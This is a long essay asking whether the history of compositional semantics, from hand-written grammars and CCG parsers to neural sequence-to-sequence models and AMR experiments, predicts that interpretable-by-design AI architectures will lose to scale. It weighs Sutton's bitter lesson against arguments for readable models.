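# What the history of compositional semantics predicts for AI systems built to be interpretable

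## Compositional semantics and AI built to be interpretable

Compositional semantics studies how the meanings of words, and the way the words combine, determine the meaning of a sentence. It grew out of logic and gave computer scientists a plan for programs that understand language. Such a program would store the meaning of each word and the rules for combining meanings, then compute the meaning of any sentence starting with its words. Neural networks trained on large amounts of text, with no such rules built in, have since overtaken these programs. Even Donatelli and Koller, who profess a passion for theoretical semantics, report in *Compositionality in Computational Linguistics* (2023) that neural models "greatly outperform" grammar-based ones across many tasks.

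In a newer research program, some AI safety researchers want to build neural networks whose internal workings people can read from the start, instead of training an opaque network and studying it afterwards. Like the grammars, these networks give up some freedom for structure, though for a different reason, and sceptics expect them to lose as the grammars did. Whether the precedent applies depends on why the grammars lost and how closely the two programs resemble each other.

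### The principle of compositionality

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), compositionality is the principle that a complex expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents together determine its meaning. The usual argument for it starts from the fact that people understand sentences they have never encountered, and that anyone who understands "Ada saw Ben" can usually understand "Ben saw Ada" too. A finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules would explain both abilities. Opponents point to expressions whose meaning seems to change with the speaker's intentions or the setting, even though none of their parts changes meaning.

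The sentence "Ada sleeps" is enough to show the method. Heim and Kratzer (1998), in *Truth-conditional Semantics and the Fregean Program*, work through a sentence of the same form, and their treatment carries over directly:

- The name "Ada" stands for an individual, Ada.
- The verb "sleeps" stands for a function f that takes an individual and returns a truth-value: f(x) = 1 (true) if x sleeps, and f(x) = 0 (false) if x does not.
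- The rule for joining a name to a verb is to apply the function to the individual. "Ada sleeps" therefore has the value f(Ada), which is 1 exactly when Ada sleeps.

The same pieces can be reused in other sentences. To interpret "Ben sleeps", we only need to add an entry for Ben. If we also add a function for "sings" and a rule that makes "sings and sleeps" true of anyone who does both, then "Ada sings and sleeps" can never be true while "Ada sleeps" is false. A program that computes meanings this way gets the inference right, and a person can point to the rule responsible.

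The German logician Gottlob Frege introduced the idea of treating part of a sentence as a function with an empty place for a name. But Janssen, in *Frege, contextuality and compositionality*, argues that the Frege of 1884 would have opposed the principle of compositionality, which is often named after him. The American logician Richard Montague applied formal logic to fragments of English, and in *Universal grammar* (1970) he saw "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) describes his approach as requiring a rule of meaning for every rule of syntax.

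Keeping to that requirement takes work. If "at most one letter" stood for an individual, as "Ada" does, then "At most one letter came yesterday morning" would imply "At most one letter came yesterday". It does not, because two more might have come in the afternoon. Montague solved this by letting every noun phrase stand for a set of properties. "Every man" stands for the properties that every man has, and even a name like "Ada" stands for the properties of its bearer. This preserves the principle but requires a more abstract notion of meaning, which a specialist had to devise. Problems of this kind carried over to semantic parsing, the task of translating sentences into formal meaning representations (logical formulas, graphs or programs) that a computer can evaluate.

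### Neural networks and their weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns lists of numbers, called vectors, into other lists of numbers. Each word enters the network as a vector. *Semantics and Deep Learning*, by Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno, gives an example in which every English word has fifty numbers, and "government" begins 0.388, −1.083, 0.450. The numbers come from how people use the word in texts. They carry information about grammar and meaning, but no single number corresponds cleanly to a feature such as "noun" or "animate".

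The network passes these vectors through many layers, multiplying them by large tables of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeating the same steps an enormous number of times. The network makes a prediction, a formula scores the error (this score is called the loss), and gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A mechanism called attention computes how much information each token draws from other tokens, without being given which words belong together. For example, the vector for "sleeps" can include information about "Ada".

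Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from ordinary text, most often by predicting the next token. In Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno's example, a model given "The cat is sitting" assigns a probability of 34% to a full stop, 23% to "on" and 8% to "under". The right answer is already in the text, so no linguist has to annotate it, and there is a vast amount of training material.

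More pretraining makes better models in a fairly regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or the computing power spent on it. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five quantities from smaller training runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became; the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. The formula lets developers estimate what a larger run will buy before they pay for it. It also gives a way to express the cost of transparency, meaning the extra compute or lost performance that a model pays for being interpretable. If a readable design needs ten times the compute of an ordinary one to reach the same loss, its cost is a factor of ten at that level.

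Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not a person can follow the resulting weights, and individual neurons (the network's small computing units) often respond to patterns that match no human concept. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, mention superposition as one suspected cause. An ordinary dense network may approximate a much larger, tidier one by packing many separate computations into the same few units. A single weight can then contribute differently to many circuits, the small sub-networks that carry out particular tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this, reporting that a large fraction of the weights in weight-sparse models had explanations of their own, which was not true of dense models. So although every weight in a dense model can be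 inspected, reading the model weight by weight is hopeless for now.

### Why some alignment researchers want readable models

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, including in situations the designers did not foresee. Behavioural tests are not enough to check this, because two models can give the same answers on every test for different reasons and then behave differently later. Someone who understood the models' internal mechanisms might be able to tell them apart before that happens.

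Gao and colleagues at OpenAI give a small example of this. They worked out from the circuit of a model trained on Python code that it estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the preceding text. They predicted that longer lists would cause errors, and found that they did. Longer lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. A bracket-counting error is very different from a dangerous goal, but the hope is that reading circuits this way would also work for things that matter more.

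Commercial developers make a version of the argument too. Adebayo, who heads the company Guide Labs, writes in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that reverse engineering trained models has produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. Guide Labs sells the alternative, so this is more a statement of its case than a neutral finding.

### By design and post hoc

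Post hoc interpretability analyses a model after ordinary training. A model is interpretable by design if its builders shape or train it so that people can understand its internal parts without reverse engineering. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of by-design work, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two approaches by a causal test: the readable components must be part of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output.

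The test matters because post hoc tools may produce unfaithful explanations, ones that do not describe the computation the model performs. A probe is a small classifier that tries to detect a concept in a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The rewriting is approximate, so an explanation built on it describes something slightly different from the model. Researchers can also alter an internal component and watch how the output changes. This gives better evidence of what the component does, but each experiment covers only a small part of the model, and the results are hard to combine into an account of the whole.

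The line between by-design and post hoc interpretability is not perfectly sharp. Some designs pass part of the information through named concepts and the rest through an unlabelled side channel, which recovers performance but loses some readability. The survey still classifies these as by-design. The OpenAI group has also trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, which turns a by-design model into a post hoc tool, though the results are preliminary.

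By-design work falls into four broad families:

- Sparse weights: training forces most of the network's connections to zero, so that each unit has only a few links to trace.
- Concept layers: the model's prediction must pass through a layer of concepts that people can name, also known as a concept bottleneck.
- Compositional or modular networks: separate components do separate jobs, and the way they combine is open to inspection. One language model of this kind gives each word several fixed "sense" vectors and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them.
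- Systems with formal guarantees: each output comes with a proof or certificate, which a separate program checks against a written specification.

Formal guarantees differ from the other approaches because the network that produced a certified output may stay opaque. People read the specification and trust the checker. Gao and colleagues do not include formal guarantees among the five design principles that organise their survey.

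### The analogy

Both programs constrain a system so that people can read its structure. A compositional grammar can assign a sentence only the meanings that its rules build from the sentence's parts. An interpretable network may be limited to a few connections or to the concepts in its concept layer. These constraints rule out some solutions that an unconstrained learner could find, and some of those may be better.

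Researchers in both fields acknowledge that these constraints can make a system less capable. Donatelli and Koller find that interpreting compositionality too strictly makes it hard to achieve broad coverage, the ability to give a usable analysis of any sentence in ordinary text. They also find that compositional structure helps a model learn the right generalisations from limited data, so the constraint has a benefit besides readability. In AI, the survey expresses hope that large models can be both transparent and competitive. The OpenAI group is much less hopeful about its own sparse models, which it considers unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

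It is less clear how much performance a system must lose to be interpretable. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, a comment in an online discussion of training for interpretability, argues that a constraint hurts performance only if it hinders the network from finding the categories that really organise its subject. By that reasoning, a grammar with the right categories should have reduced performance only a little, and so should an interpretable network with the right concepts, but someone has to find those categories and concepts first.

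The two programs also differ in at least three respects.

| | Compositional language systems | AI built to be interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Correct meanings for sentences, and correct inferences from them | Knowledge of how a model reaches its outputs, as a check on its safety |
| Evaluator | Benchmarks with reference answers, and customers comparing products | Researchers or auditors who inspect the model's internals, alongside ordinary performance tests |
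| Who writes the structure | Linguists wrote the early grammars; later systems learned word meanings from annotated sentences, within a form that people had chosen | Researchers choose the constraint and training usually fills in the content, though people often choose the concepts in a concept layer |

The last row matters a good deal to people who propose structured AI today. *Research Agenda* is a plan for producing a model of the world in readable symbolic form. It responds to the objection that symbolic methods have already failed by proposing only "a process that outputs a symbolic world-model", not learning by symbolic methods. No such system exists yet, and the author describes the plan's estimate of three to five years as optimistic.

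There are three camps on what the history implies. The first expects interpretable architectures to lose to scale, as the grammars did. This follows the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that general methods which exploit growing compute beat methods built on human knowledge. The second thinks the history does not apply, because safety gives people a reason to accept a weaker system that they can check. The third would leave the main model opaque and keep the readable structure outside it. The camps disagree about whether structure itself failed or only hand-written structure, whether the drawbacks of transparency grow with scale, and whether the parts of a structured model keep their intended meaning. They also disagree about whether analysing ordinary trained models can provide transparency instead, and about who has ever been willing to pay for structured and interpretable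 systems.

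## How compositional systems fared on language benchmarks

All three camps accept roughly the same results. Many come from one narrow task, answering questions about a database, where it is easy to check whether a program has interpreted the question correctly.

People wrote the first such programs by hand. *Semantic Parsing*, Mooney's talk on the field's history, describes LUNAR, which Bill Woods built in 1973 to answer scientists' questions about moon rocks. Mooney says this approach did not scale because each new database needed a new grammar. In the 1990s researchers instead gave a program example questions, each with a formula for its meaning, and had it learn the grammar.

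GeoQuery became a standard test of these programs. It has 880 English questions about US geography, each paired with a formula that a computer can run against a database of about 800 facts. The questions range from plain ones, such as "what is the capital of utah?", to puzzles, such as "what states border states that border states that border states that border texas?"

### One question, step by step

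A simpler GeoQuery question is "What states border Texas?" Zettlemoyer and Collins (2005), in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, parsed it with a Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG). In a CCG, the lexicon gives each word a meaning and a category that determines how the word combines with its neighbours.

The basic categories here are S for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase and N for a noun. Slashes combine these into other categories. An expression of category A/B combines with a B on its right to form an A, and one of category A\B does the same with a B on its left. A verb like "border" is (S\NP)/NP because it combines with a noun phrase on its right and then another on its left to form a sentence.

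The meanings are functions, like the one for "sleeps" in the previous section. The symbol λx marks x as a function's input, so λx.state(x) is the function that returns "true" for states and "false" for everything else. The symbol ∧ means "and".

| Word | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What | (S/(S\NP))/N | λf.λg.λx.f(x) ∧ g(x) |
| states | N | λx.state(x) |
| border | (S\NP)/NP | λx.λy.borders(y, x) |
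| Texas | NP | texas |

The entry for "what" looks forbidding, but it only takes two properties, f and g, and returns the things that have both. The parser then needs three steps:

1. "Border" combines with "Texas" on its right. Putting texas in place of x gives λy.borders(y, texas), the property of bordering Texas, with category S\NP.
2. "What" combines with "states" on its right. This fills in f and gives λg.λx.state(x) ∧ g(x), with category S/(S\NP).
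3. "What states" combines with "border Texas". This fills in g and gives λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas), with category S.

The final formula picks out everything that is a state and borders Texas: Arkansas, Louisiana, New Mexico and Oklahoma.

### Learning the lexicon

Zettlemoyer and Collins's program learned most of its lexicon entries from 600 GeoQuery questions paired with formulas, although the data did not show which word contributed which part of a formula. The program started with a small lexicon of place names from the database and a few general words, such as "what", that the researchers had defined by hand.

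A procedure called GENLEX then generated candidates for the rest. It applied ten rules to each formula to propose categories, such as a noun phrase for a constant like texas, or a transitive verb for a relation between two things, like borders. It then paired every proposed category with every string of consecutive words in the sentence.

Most of the guesses are wrong. In *From utterances to logical forms*, MacCartney (2014) works through the sentence "Texas borders Kansas", which contains six strings of words. Applying just two of the ten rules yields three categories, and pairing each string with each category gives 18 entries. Only three of these are right, and one of the wrong ones makes "borders" a name for Kansas.

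To sort the good entries from the bad, the program gives each one a weight. The score of a parse is the sum of the weights of the entries in it, and the probability of a formula L with parse T, given the sentence S, is

P(L, T | S) = exp(score of L, T) / (sum of exp(score) over all parses of S)

Learning alternates between two steps. The program parses each training question using all the candidate entries and keeps only those in the best-scoring parse that produces the correct formula. It then adjusts the weights to make the correct formulas more probable. On GeoQuery, this cut the average number of candidate entries per question from 393.8 to 5.1. The surviving entries with the highest weights closely resemble those a linguist would write. For example, "states" is a noun, and "run through" is a transitive verb meaning "traverse".

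On the 280 test questions, Zettlemoyer and Collins' parser had a precision of 96.25%, the share of the questions it parsed that it got exactly right. Its recall, the share of all questions that it got right, was only 79.29%. These figures imply that it returned nothing for about 50 questions and a wrong formula for fewer than ten. An older system, COCKTAIL, had almost the same recall and lower precision, even though people had given it a much fuller lexicon.

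### A phrasing that broke the parser

The program could not parse the question "Through which states does the Mississippi run?" It could learn "run through" as a unit, but here "through" comes at the front of the sentence, and no GENLEX rule produces an entry for "run" that handles this word order. When Zettlemoyer and Collins tested the method within the training set, it failed to parse 9.3% of the questions. They could have added a rule for prepositions at the front of a sentence, but that would have covered only one of many English constructions.

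The problem is worse with spontaneous language. ATIS, a collection of travel enquiries, contains requests such as "on may four atlanta to denver delta flight 257". To handle these, Zettlemoyer and Collins, in *Online Learning of Relaxed CCG Grammars for Parsing to Logical Form*, loosened the grammar in 2007:

- Unusual word order: in "flights one way", the phrase "one way" has category N/N and so needs a noun on its right. New rules let it combine with a noun on its left as well.
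- Missing words: in "flights boston to new york", no word marks Boston as the origin. A type-changing rule turns the noun phrase "boston" into a modifier that means "from Boston".
- Surplus words: if a sentence still has no parse, the parser tries again and may skip words, at a cost.

These rules allow many bad parses. The type-changing rule, for example, could just as easily give "boston" the meaning "to Boston". Zettlemoyer and Collins conceded that many of the new parses would be "suspect from a linguistic perspective", and relied on learned weights to penalise harmful uses of the rules.

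Removing the learned weights lowered the system's score more than removing either set of rules. On ATIS development data, the full system had an F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) of 80.35%. The score fell to 72.19% without the word-order rules, to 65.58% without the rules for missing words, and to 52.95% with all the rules but no learned weights to control them.

On GeoQuery, the looser grammar and a new learning algorithm raised recall to 83.2%, and word skipping raised it to 86.07%. But word skipping also produced more wrong formulas, which lowered precision to 91.63%. Donatelli and Koller call such changes to CCG "ad hoc" and note that CCG parsers needed them even for GeoQuery, a small dataset with very schematic language, and later needed similar ones for broader text.

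### From grammars to sequence-to-sequence networks

All of these parsers learned from formulas that trained people had to write. In *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011) removed that requirement by training on questions and answers alone. For "What is the largest state?" the data would contain only "Alaska". Their program searches for formulas that return the right answer and adjusts its weights to make those formulas more likely. It beat every earlier system on two standard benchmarks without using any annotated formulas. However, this kind of training can reward a wrong formula that happens to return the right answer. For example, a formula for the state with the highest mountain also returns "Alaska".

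In 2016 two groups replaced the grammar with a neural network. Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention*, used a sequence-to-sequence model, a design already applied to translation. A recurrent network, which processes words one at a time, turns the question into vectors. A second network then writes the formula symbol by symbol, using attention to draw on the relevant words. The model has no lexicon or categories, and it has to learn even to close its brackets.

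Dong and Lapata still trained their model on annotated formulas, and they did some of the work by hand. Before training, a simple procedure replaced names and numbers with labels for their types. On Jobs640, a set of 640 questions about job listings, the model's accuracy was 87.1% with the procedure and as low as 70.7% without it.

A variant that wrote formulas as trees, from the top down, reached 90.0% on the same questions. The 2005 CCG parser had reached 79.3%, and the parser by Liang and colleagues 90.7%. So the networks did better than the early grammar but only about as well as the best compositional system. They required less labour, because Dong and Lapata could use the same method on four datasets with different formal languages without writing a lexicon for any of them.

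Jia and Liang (2016), in *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing*, reached 89.3% on GeoQuery with another sequence-to-sequence model. They used the same 280 test questions as Zettlemoyer and Collins, but counted a formula as correct if it returned the right answer, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. They claimed the record only among systems with comparable supervision, which excluded the earlier parser by Liang and colleagues.

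A grammar also contributed 4.3 points to the network's score. Jia and Liang extracted it automatically from the training questions and used it to generate new ones. Given "what states border texas?" and "what is the highest mountain in ohio?", the grammar can swap the states and make the same change in the formulas. It can also treat "states border texas" as a phrase that stands for a set of states, and generate a question about the highest mountain in those states.

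This relies on compositionality, because the rest of the question has to keep its meaning when one phrase changes. But the grammar no longer had to cover every question a user might ask. It only had to be correct for the questions it generated, and the network could handle the others.

Ten years of work raised compositional parsers' scores on GeoQuery from 79% to about 90%, and the first neural parsers did about as well with far less engineering. The grammars did much worse on ordinary text than on database questions.

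### Ordinary text

Linguists spent years writing large grammars of English by hand. According to Donatelli and Koller, even the largest can analyse the syntax of only about 85% of the sentences in a news corpus, and wrongly reject the rest as ungrammatical. If the failures were independent, such a grammar would have about a one in five chance of analysing every sentence in a ten-sentence news story. The grammar must also give each sentence a meaning, and Donatelli and Koller cite a report that this semantic component takes up 95% of the development time.

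Neural parsers return an analysis for every sentence, though it may be wrong. For most products, this is better than a grammar that sometimes returns nothing. This is less clear where a confident mistake is dangerous, because a missing analysis is at least easy to recognize as a failure.

A parser that does produce a correct formula may still not know enough to use it. Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one text implies another, and the logical approach is to translate both into formulas and have a theorem prover look for a proof. Mooney gives the pair "A man is slicing a pickle" and "A guy is cutting a cucumber". Leaving out the variables for who does what to whom, the formulas say

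- there is a man, a slicing and a pickle
- there is a guy, a cutting and a cucumber

A prover can't derive one sentence from the other unless it is given the facts that men are guys, that slicing is cutting and that pickles are cucumbers. Other pairs need other facts, and there is no obvious end to them. Mooney and colleagues tried to generate the missing rules automatically from word vectors. A rule such as "a man is a guy" was given a weight based on how similar the words were, instead of being treated as simply true, and the system estimated the probability of the conclusion. The method still represented sentences in logical form but no longer required strict proof.

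Sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is favourable, suited compositional methods better. In 2013 Richard Socher and colleagues published a treebank, a collection of parsed sentences, drawn from film reviews. People had rated each sentence and the phrases inside it. The paper also introduced a neural network that followed the parse tree, combining the vectors of two smaller phrases into a vector for the larger one, so it could learn how "not" changes "good".

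Models that take in plain text without a tree have since passed it. *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan, 2026) reports that two such models scored about 96 out of 100 on a two-way version of the task after training on 10,000 examples. These models had also been pretrained on vast amounts of text, so the comparison does not isolate what the tree contributed. A later section covers more direct tests of whether trees matter.

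### Abstract Meaning Representation

The systems so far worked in small domains or on single tasks. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is an attempt to write down the meaning of any English sentence in one format. Its modern form dates from 2013. An AMR is a graph in which the nodes stand for concepts and the links for relations between them. Mansouri (2025), in *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation*, gives this one for "The boy ate the apple":

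```
(e / eat-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (a / apple))
```

The label eat-01 refers to a particular sense of "eat" in PropBank, a catalogue of verbs and their roles. ARG0 is the eater and ARG1 is the food. "The apple was eaten by the boy" has the same graph, because AMR ignores differences in syntax. The letters e, b and a name the nodes, so a graph can use one node twice. In the graph for "He wants to go", a single node represents both the person who wants and the person who goes.

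The format leaves out many distinctions, such as those between "John eats" and "John is eating" and between "cat" and "cats". Mansouri points out that "Only John ate the apple" and "John only ate the apple" get the same graph, though they differ in meaning. The format also gives different graphs to "He was absent" and "He was not present", which mean the same thing.

People have to draw these graphs before a parser can learn to produce them. The first official release, in 2014, had about 13,000 annotated sentences, and the third, in 2020, had about 59,000. Annotating that many sentences takes a lot of skilled work, but they are still a tiny fraction of the amount of text a language model trains on.

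### Coverage, annotation and hidden steps

These cases show at least three different reasons why compositional systems fell behind.

One problem is coverage. A grammar cannot analyze a sentence that uses a construction its rules do not allow, and a theorem prover finds no proof when it lacks a fact the proof needs. Looser rules and learned weights reduce the problem, but they also produce more wrong analyses.

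Even a learned grammar needs annotated examples, and annotating sentences with formulas or graphs costs far more than collecting raw text. Liang and colleagues showed that this cost was partly avoidable by training a parser on questions paired with answers, without formulas. Sequence-to-sequence parsers still trained on formulas, so they did not avoid the cost. Pretraining later let neural models learn most of what they needed from unannotated text.

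The third reason is that a compositional parser needs the steps between a sentence and its meaning, and the training data hardly ever contains them. An AMR corpus pairs a sentence with a finished graph but doesn't show how the words combine to produce it. Researchers must construct those steps with rules of thumb or have the program infer them, as GENLEX did. A sequence-to-sequence network can train directly on the pairs. Donatelli and Koller describe the missing steps as a bottleneck that still puts compositional parsers at a disadvantage. Training on answers alone reduces annotation work but makes this problem harder, because the data then omits the formula as well as the steps that lead to it.

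The sentiment treebank is a partial exception. Its annotators did label the intermediate phrases, and models without trees passed it anyway.

Networks built to be interpretable share only some of these difficulties. A network with sparse weights returns an output for any input, so it cannot fail for lack of a parse, and it can train on ordinary text. A concept bottleneck is closer to the old systems if people have to choose the concepts and label examples of them. The problem of hidden steps could return in any design that assigns particular jobs to particular components but is trained only on the final output.

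### Adding AMR to language models

If all three problems were solved, a language model could receive a reasonable analysis of each sentence. Researchers can come close to testing whether this would help, because automatic parsers can now produce an AMR graph for almost any sentence. The researchers write the graph out as text and place it next to the original sentence, so the model still has the sentence and can learn to ignore the graph if it isn't useful.

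AMR helped earlier language models with tasks such as summarisation and extracting information from text, but results with newer models are mixed. *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (Raut, Zhu and Pacheco, 2025) added AMR graphs to the prompts of three small models. When the prompt also contained three worked examples, the graphs lowered the F1 score of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 from 59% to 52% on questions about short passages.

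Dialogue summaries were the exception. With no worked examples in the prompt, the graphs raised the similarity between Llama's summaries and human ones from 66% to 76%. The other two models did not show similar gains. Ordinary training gave Llama most of the same benefit. After Raut and colleagues trained it on the task, it reached 75% without graphs, and adding them raised the score by just one point.

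The strongest evidence for AMR came from Zhang and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that training Llama 3.1 on text with AMR graphs improved its scores on a wide range of tasks. In September 2026 Nguyen and colleagues tried to reproduce this result on nine of the original ten tasks, including translation, sentiment and writing database queries, and added a second model, Qwen3. Both models have about 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They trained each model on all the tasks together and on each task separately, using five random seeds for each setup.

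The 36 comparisons between text alone and text with AMR covered two models, two training methods and nine tasks. Only two showed a statistically significant difference. AMR raised Llama's score on database queries from 57.1 to 58.3 and lowered Qwen's score on an entailment task from 92.4 to 91.2. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 36 comparisons would be significant by chance if AMR had no effect.

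The earlier gains seem to have come from a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues reported that the model trained on text alone scored 35.5 on the entailment task, little better than guessing among the three possible answers. BERT, a much older and smaller model, gets about 91% of these questions right, as did Llama with text alone in the new tests. Zhang and colleagues' version with added structure scored 54.9, which looked like a large improvement only because the baseline was so low. Nguyen and colleagues suspect an error in the experimental setup, but could not find the exact fault because Zhang and colleagues had not released their code.

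Scores on several of the nine tasks were already above 90, which left little room for improvement, so Nguyen and colleagues added four harder tasks with longer texts, including news summaries and logical reading comprehension. AMR brought no meaningful gain on these tasks either. They also ran the nine original tasks once on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. AMR did better in nine of the 18 comparisons and worse in the other nine.

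A further experiment suggests that the graphs do not help because their relations add little beyond the concepts they connect. Nguyen and colleagues took 178 sentences and wrote out the relations in each AMR graph as plain English statements. They then measured how well the models could predict those statements, using perplexity, a score that is lower when the prediction is better. For the standard version of Llama, perplexity was 4.42 given the sentence alone, 3.64 given the sentence and its graph, and 3.72 when the researchers removed the relations and left only a list of the graph's concepts. For the standard version of Qwen, the list worked slightly better than the full graph.

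So the relations that AMR is designed to represent added almost nothing to what these models could already get from the sentence. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether AMR would help if it were introduced during pretraining, when a model is still learning to extract those relations from text.

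## The case that interpretable architectures will lose to scale too

The plan to build interpretable AI could fail in two ways. An interpretable model might be possible but still lose to a cheaper opaque one, as the grammars did. Or a highly capable model might be hard to interpret whatever its design. People who expect interpretable architectures to lose make both arguments, and semantic parsing is only a small part of their evidence.

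### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error.

Sutton argues that when a researcher has a fixed amount of computing power, the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know about the subject, and that this works for a while. But computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and soon after a typical project ends, far more of it is available. The added knowledge doesn't grow in the same way, and it tends to complicate the program so that the program makes poor use of the new hardware. A method that can always use more computation eventually overtakes one that relies on added knowledge. Sutton names two such methods: search, which tries out many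 possibilities, and learning.

In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced early programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes.

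Sutton mentions that statistics and computation gradually came to dominate language understanding too, though it is not one of his main cases. The history of semantic parsing fits his argument fairly well, since neural models pulled clearly ahead only after pretraining let developers use far more computation on language.

Sutton leaves room for some built-in structure. He writes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", although in practice they tend to. He acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect an ear in one corner can detect it in the others. People had to devise convolution, but it builds in a fact about images in general and no specific knowledge of ears.

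Sutton opposes building in the contents of a mind, such as particular ways of thinking about space or objects. He calls these contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so he thinks a program has to find them for itself. By this standard, a concept layer looks a lot like a grammar, at least when people choose the concepts. Weight sparsity looks more like convolution, because requiring most connections to be zero builds in no facts about the world.

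The argument can still apply to sparse networks. Sutton cares most about how well a method uses extra computation, and a constraint can waste computation even if it contains no human knowledge. Convolution reduces the number of weights and the amount of training data a model needs, whereas weight sparsity makes models very expensive to train. Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's paper on sparse transformers, writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity comes at "a terrible cost".

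Understanding a model can help people scale it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives an example. Transformers need some signal of word order, and early ones used absolute encodings, which mark each token's position in the text. By studying what trained models had learned, researchers found the limits of these encodings and designed others that helped models handle much longer texts. Some sceptics apply the lesson to all interpretability research because they assume that anything people learn from looking inside a model will end up as another hand-made part. The new encodings are a counterexample, because they put no knowledge of language into the model. However, nobody in this case was trying to make the model itself readable.

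### Human text is human knowledge

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) questions whether language models are an example of the lesson. A "hard" reading of Sutton is that scale is all anyone needs, which Rogers thinks few language researchers seriously believe. A "soft" reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have lost to methods relying on computation. Rogers objects that language models rely on both.

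A chess program can generate as many games as its owners can pay for, and the rules determine who won, but someone has to write the text that language models train on. Larger models needed more of it, so in Rogers's view scaling made the field more dependent on human knowledge. Developers also select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. Rogers argues that text written by models doesn't remove this dependence, because it can teach a model what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summary still have to come from people.

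Sutton partly agrees. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he described language models as "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" and expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If he is right, language models would be the next approach to lose.

Rogers's point is weaker where a computer can check the answer. In mathematics, a model can have the goal of finding a proof, as Sutton conceded to Patel, and it can learn from its own attempts much as a chess program does. For ordinary language, though, Rogers seems to be right. If so, what lost was the use of specially written rules and annotations, rather than the use of human knowledge. The winning systems used far more human knowledge than the grammars had, and they got it from text that people had written for other reasons. A sparse network can use the same text.

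### Would any equally good model be as hard to read?

Cost aside, a readable model of similar ability might not exist. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have complained about "giant inscrutable matrices", the tables of weights in modern AI, and suggested that researchers look for a more readable alternative. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, thinks there probably isn't one, for these reasons:

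1. Every generally intelligent system known so far consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Brains do, and so do the networks that replaced decades of specialised software.
2. Among such systems, networks built from matrices are the easiest to study. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, and just measuring the strength of one connection can be a major undertaking. A network's weights are in a file that anyone with access can copy.
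3. The remaining difficulty comes from the subject the network has learned. Image networks contain detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces. Text covers everything people can discuss, including things that don't exist, so a model that predicts it well has to represent far more.
4. Any other model that predicts text as well as a transformer will therefore be hard to interpret too, at least initially.

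1a3orn admits that the first step is not a proof. That hardly matters here, because sparse networks and concept layers are also made of connected units. The argument depends mostly on the third step, and a model of everything people write about must indeed contain a great deal. But two models could contain the same amount and differ in how easy they are to understand.

There is some evidence that they do. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed size, making a model sparser made it easier to read but worse at prediction. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that also making the models bigger produced "increasingly capable models with increasingly simple circuits". So a model's loss does not determine how simple its circuits are. However, the researchers measured this on simple, hand-picked tasks, with models much weaker than GPT-4, the model 1a3orn had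 in mind. 1a3orn also concedes that people can make current systems somewhat easier to read, so the disagreement is over whether anything *substantially* easier exists.

Older systems may also look more readable than they are. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). The example is a standard diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The labels make the diagram seem easy to understand. If someone replaces them with random strings, the mathematics stays the same, but the reader no longer knows what any of it is about.

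The same is true of the formula for "What states border Texas?", λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas). If the programmers renamed "borders" to "r17" in both the parser and the database, a computer would return the same four states. A reader would have to work out what "r17" meant from how the system used it. Wentworth considers this the same job interpretability researchers do when they try to find out what a neuron represents.

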